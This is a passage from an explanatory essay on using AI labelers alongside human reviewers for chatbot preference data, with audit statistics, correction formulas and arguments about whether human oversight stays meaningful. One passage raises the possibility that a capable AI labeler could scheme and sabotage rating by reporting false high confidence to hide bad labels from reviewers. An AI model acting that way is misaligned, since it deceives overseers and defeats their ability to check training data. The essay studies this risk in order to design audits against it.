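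A reviewer can also judge first and see the AI's material afterward, as the radiologists in MASAI did with the AI's marks. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which asking for an initial decision reduced over-reliance. The developer gets both a blind label and a revised one, and can check whether the revisions are improvements. In the Swedish rereading study, radiologists withdrew a suspicion of cancer in 168 readings after they had access to the AI. They were right in 111 of them, but in the other 57 the woman had cancer. A developer needs counts like these to decide whether the second look does more good than harm. The second look takes extra time, so a developer with many cheap labels might use it only on a sample.

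Showing reviewers the AI's evidence without its verdict works best when the choice between two responses depends on something reviewers can check, such as a source for a disputed claim or the result of running a program. In matters of taste, it is hard to find evidence that doesn't steer them. A note that one response is twice as long as the other is accurate, but it makes length seem important. The AI also selects the evidence, and a one-sided selection could lead reviewers to the AI's conclusion without stating it.

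Warnings and disclosure have not reliably kept reviewers from relying too much on AI. Jain and colleagues warned their raters in several places that the AI's summary and evidence could mislead them, but the raters still relied on the AI too much. In Schroeder and colleagues' study, marking suggestions as AI-generated did little to stop crowdworkers from following them. Hiding the source probably wouldn't help either. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

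General training about AI may not be enough to protect reviewers from wrong suggestions. In another trial that Sánchez covers, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, but those who received deliberately wrong suggestions still reasoned less accurately than those who didn't. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

The evidence is too mixed to settle whether reviewers should know that the AI has deferred. A developer can avoid the question by mixing deferred pairs with ordinary ones and presenting them all in the same way, which also brings the set that reviewers see closer to the usual mix. Reviewers then have to label some pairs that the AI could have labeled. Alternatively, the developer can randomly choose which reviewers see a notice and compare the two groups' accuracy. Detecting an effect as small as the 3.5 points in the photograph study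 would take about 3,100 independent labels in each group, or more than 120 hours of work per group at 25 labels an hour. A project too small to collect that many labels has no good way to find out whether a notice would help its reviewers.

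## What would make the arrangement real oversight

A developer lets an AI labeler settle 900,000 of a million preference pairs and sends the other 100,000 to people. Do people still oversee the training? The argument that they do has four premises:

1. People get the cases where their judgment matters.
2. The labels accepted without review are as accurate as the developer claims.
3. Reviewers judge independently of the AI.
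4. The reviewers' verdicts change the trained model.

If all four conditions hold, people keep control over what the chatbot learns while reading only a tenth of the pairs. If one fails, the developer may still get good labels cheaply, but people have much less control than they seem to.

### Whether people get the cases that matter

A low confidence score means that the AI is unsure, not that a person would know better, that a mistake would do harm, or that the public should decide the question. So reviewers may spend time on pairs like the gold and silver necklaces, where opinion is evenly split, while the AI confidently approves a wrong drug dose.

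A defender of deferral can reply that the AI's doubt is still a useful clue. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, people outperformed the AI on the sentences where it was least confident. The developer can also bring in human judgment in other ways, such as sending every pair about drug doses to a reviewer, settling matters of style with a written rule, and asking a representative group about contested political questions.

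With those additions the premise is reasonable. But it depends largely on them, and each covers only a kind of case that somebody anticipated.

### Whether the accepted labels are as good as claimed

Training on the AI's labels changes the pairs that later need labeling, so a guarantee established for a deferral threshold can stop holding. Reviewers wouldn't notice, because they see only the pairs the AI defers and not the ones it labels itself (the selective-labels problem). A second AI is a weak check, since AI labelers share blind spots.

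Upgrading the AI labeler also puts old test results in doubt. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) point out in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that replacing the judging model can change the scores even when the responses stay the same.

A developer can check the claim at any time by having people relabel some of the accepted pairs, but this helps only if the developer does it. Passing a test last spring doesn't show that the threshold works for this month's labels.

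### Whether reviewers judge independently

Reviewers tend to follow AI verdicts they can see, as Schroeder and colleagues' crowdworkers did, and some may ask a chatbot without saying so. The European Data Protection Supervisor's report on automated decisions (EDPS, 2025) lists three wrong assumptions about human overseers: that they know what to do, are able to do it, and have "fitting intentions". Overseers are also often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review, according to Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan (quoted by Hindi (2025) in *Green*).

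Hiding the AI's verdict from reviewers removes its most direct influence on them. The developer can then measure the remaining influence with known-answer cases, pairs that a panel has already settled, mixed into the reviewers' queue so that they look like any other pair.

Suppose reviewers get 90% of these pairs right when they see nothing from the AI. The developer then shows a wrong AI verdict beside some of them, and accuracy falls to 60%. If a is the share of cases on which reviewers simply copy the AI, then

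(1 − a) × 0.90 = 0.60

so reviewers copy it a third of the time. Twenty reviewers who each judge 30 such pairs give 600 answers, enough to estimate the 60% with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. For a single reviewer with 30 pairs the standard error is about 9 points, so the test says more about the display than about any one person.

Test cases with known answers have to be clear-cut, but most deferred cases aren't, so a reviewer can pass the test and still handle close calls badly. A reviewer who pastes everything into a chatbot will also pass if the chatbot can solve the pairs. The most useful test pairs are therefore ones that people agree on but AI labelers confidently get wrong. These are uncommon, but Rao and Callison-Burch found some.

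An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine argues that tests of human oversight should be mandatory because the European Union's AI Act assumes that systems are designed to make oversight effective. Article 14 of the Act requires that people overseeing high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, be able to stay aware of automation bias. This requirement applies from December 2, 2027, or from August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

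### How much 10% of the labels can change

Reviewers affect the training data only where they disagree with the AI. If they overrule it on 40% of the 100,000 deferred pairs, they change 40,000 of the million labels, or 4%. Many of those pairs are close calls, where one reviewer's vote for the shorter response offsets another's vote for the longer one. Jain and colleagues found a small gain from deferral, but they didn't train a model on the labels, so the effect on a chatbot is unknown.

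Even reviewers with a firm and consistent view may change little. Imagine an AI labeler that picks the longer response in 70% of all pairs, and reviewers who pick it in only 40% of the pairs they receive. In the combined labels, the longer response wins in

0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.67

of the pairs. A reward model that used nothing but length would then give the longer response a lead of 0.71 in its score, compared with 0.85 if the AI had labeled everything. The reviewers preferred short responses, and the chatbot still learns to write long ones.

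The influence of human labels depends on more than their share of the total. A reward model learns most from the pairs it predicts badly, so consistent verdicts on close calls affect it more than further labels on obvious pairs. The developer can also count each human label several times. In the length example, each human label would need a weight of 18 to cancel the AI's preference.

A better option is to use the human verdicts to correct the other labels. Xu and colleagues did this and got large gains with human labels on only 6% of the pairs.

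So reviewing a tenth of the labels can be enough, but only if somebody also uses the reviewers' decisions to correct the labels the AI didn't defer. Plain deferral leaves those accepted labels unchanged. If reviewers keep overruling the AI because it favors length, somebody has to change the AI's instructions and relabel the accepted pairs.

### Checking accepted labels at random

If 2% of 900,000 accepted labels are wrong, 18,000 errors go unseen. An audit sample can estimate that error rate without relying on the AI's confidence, because every accepted pair is equally likely to be chosen.

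Suppose people check 300 pairs and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean result would be

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049

or about 5%. The developer can therefore be 95% certain that the rate is below about 1%. That still leaves room for some 9,000 wrong labels. Finding a few errors raises the limit quickly.

| Errors in 300 checks | Upper limit on the error rate (95% certainty) | Wrong labels there could be among 900,000 |
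|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 9,000 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 19,000 |
| 6 | 3.9% | 35,000 |

At 25 pairs an hour, 300 checks take 12 hours, a small price next to the 4,000 hours for the deferred pairs.

A single checker also makes mistakes. If the AI is wrong on 2% of the accepted pairs and the checker is independently wrong on 5%, they will disagree on nearly 7%. A panel should therefore review every disagreement before anyone counts it as an AI error. The panel won't be able to settle some pairs, because rating criteria may allow more than one valid reading, as Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) note in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. The developer should count these unsettled pairs separately.

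Small random samples almost never catch rare errors, however serious. If one accepted label in 10,000 favors a response with a dangerous drug dose, there are 90 such labels in total. Checking 300 labels at random has a 3% chance of finding even one of them. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30,000 checks, or 1,200 hours.

Stratified sampling takes far fewer checks when the developer knows which types of pairs are likely to contain errors. If all 90 errors are among 9,000 medical pairs, the rate there is 1%, and 300 checks of medical pairs have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The developer still needs the general sample to find errors in types of pairs nobody suspected.

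Errors seem to cluster by type. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compared human scores with those of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on 242 customer service conversations. On telecom calls, human and AI scores for efficiency were close, but the human scores on two safety measures were three to six times the AI scores.

The developer should draw the sample after the AI has finished labeling, so that nothing about a pair can reveal that a person will check it. The developer should also repeat the audit whenever the prompts, the chatbot or the labeler changes. Deciding beforehand what result would lead to relabeling also helps, because a bad audit is otherwise easy to explain away.

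### Correcting an AI estimate with human labels

Developers also use AI labelers to score finished models, for example to estimate what share of a chatbot's answers are acceptable. They can correct such a score with a human-labeled sample. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) does this using a method from 1978 that was originally meant for diagnostic tests.

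Let θ be the true share of acceptable answers. The AI's sensitivity, q₁, is the share of acceptable answers that it accepts, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of unacceptable answers that it rejects. The share it accepts overall is

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the corrected score:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose an AI labeler accepts 90% of good answers (a sensitivity of 0.9) and rejects 70% of bad ones (a specificity of 0.7). If it accepts 60% of a chatbot's answers, the estimated share of good answers is 50%. If 90% were good, it would accept only 84%. The labeler therefore overrates weak chatbots and underrates strong ones, and an improvement from 50% to 90% good answers raises its acceptance rate by only 24 points.

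The correction still works if the new chatbot is better or worse than the one in the human-labeled sample, as long as q₁ and q₀ stay the same. They may change if, for instance, the AI is more lenient with long answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest correcting long and short answers separately, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) has a version of the correction for labelers whose accuracy is uneven.

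The human labels might give a more precise estimate without the AI. With 100 acceptable and 100 unacceptable answers used to estimate q₁ and q₀, a corrected estimate of 50% has a margin of error of about 9 points. If people rated 200 random answers instead, the margin would be about 7 points. For the correction to give the smaller margin, an AI with equal sensitivity and specificity needs more than 85% on both, even in the most favorable case. On votes from Chatbot Arena, none of the AI labelers in the 2026 conference version by Lee, Zeng and colleagues was accurate enough, although the stronger ones came closer.

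Nor does the correction repair any labels. It can tell a developer that about 18,000 accepted labels are wrong, but not which ones.

### How many human labels an AI can save

More sophisticated methods combine human and AI labels so that the result is never less precise than human labels alone. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that no such method can save more than a share ρ² of the human labels, however many AI labels the developer adds. Here ρ is the correlation between the AI's verdicts and the true ones.

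They then showed that ρ² can't exceed one half when the AI judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. In that case, a developer who would need 1,000 human labels without AI still needs at least 500 with it.

Suppose a new model gets 50 of 1,000 answers wrong, and an AI labeler judges 90% of the 1,000 correctly. The labeler makes 100 mistakes while trying to count 50 wrong answers, so its verdicts are weak evidence of the true number.

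In experiments on a knowledge test and on chatbot comparisons, Dorner and colleagues found that AI labelers saved more than half of the human labels only when leading models judged a much weaker one. The limit on savings is higher when judging is much easier than the task itself. An AI labeler that makes half as many mistakes as the model it judges could save up to three quarters of the human labels.

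The same mathematics applies to audits. Suppose 98% of the accepted labels are right, and a second AI catches 80% of the wrong ones while wrongly flagging 3% of the right ones. Even a checker this accurate would reduce the number of human labels needed to estimate the error rate by at most 27%. That limit assumes random sampling, so a developer can do somewhat better by checking flagged labels at a higher rate and weighting the results to correct for it.

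### Whether people should stay when AI labels are better

Jain and colleagues, whose AI was already more accurate than their raters overall, give three reasons to keep people involved.

Their argument from capability is that AI skill is uneven. A model that is better than people on average may still fail on particular problems, and a person may catch a response that exploits the AI's weaknesses. This claim is about current abilities, so progress could make it false. The argument also justifies human review only where the developer can identify the cases that people judge better.

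Human values keep changing, and an AI is unlikely to work out what people want in completely new situations without asking them. This argument from values still holds as models improve, but it supports asking people about new questions and general principles, where their answers carry authority, more than it supports paying a contractor to judge one more pair among hundreds of thousands.

Jain and colleagues' argument from trust is that a capable AI might scheme and sabotage the rating process. People can do that too, but institutions have long experience of guarding against untrustworthy people. Deferral is a poor defense because the AI's own confidence determines which labels people see, so an AI could hide a bad label by reporting high confidence. A random audit doesn't depend on the AI's reported confidence, so of the three arguments, this one supports audits most strongly and deferral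 least.

Jain and colleagues expect the human role to change. People might train and test the AI labelers, or write the rules the labelers follow, instead of labeling training pairs themselves. Shah and colleagues likewise don't plan to rely purely on human overseers for sufficiently powerful systems.

### When review becomes a formality

The opposing view is that human oversight can do harm if the overseers can't do the job. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies assign to them. The policies therefore give a false sense of security and make faulty algorithms look legitimate. When something goes wrong, the blame can fall on the human overseer instead of the agency or the vendor.

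The criticism applies well to deferral. A developer can truthfully say that people reviewed 100,000 labels, and an outsider may take this as assurance about the other 900,000.

Others accept much of the diagnosis but still support human oversight. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* calls it a necessary safeguard that may remain "an illusion of control" unless its conditions are explicit. The paper proposes building oversight into the structure of a system instead of asking people to approve its outputs. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that the neglected question is when oversight is effective. The European Data Protection Supervisor's remedies include stable, healthy and fair working conditions for human overseers.

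Preference labeling also differs from the government decisions that Green studied. Someone who loses a benefit has a claim to human review of their case. Nobody has such a claim about a single preference label, which matters only through its effect on the trained model. Statistical checks are therefore a better substitute for individual review in labeling than in a benefits office.

Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan. A chatbot developer's evidence would be audit results, reviewers' scores on cases with known answers, and a record of what changed when reviewers overruled the AI. An outside body could draw the audit sample so that the developer doesn't choose which of its labels get checked.
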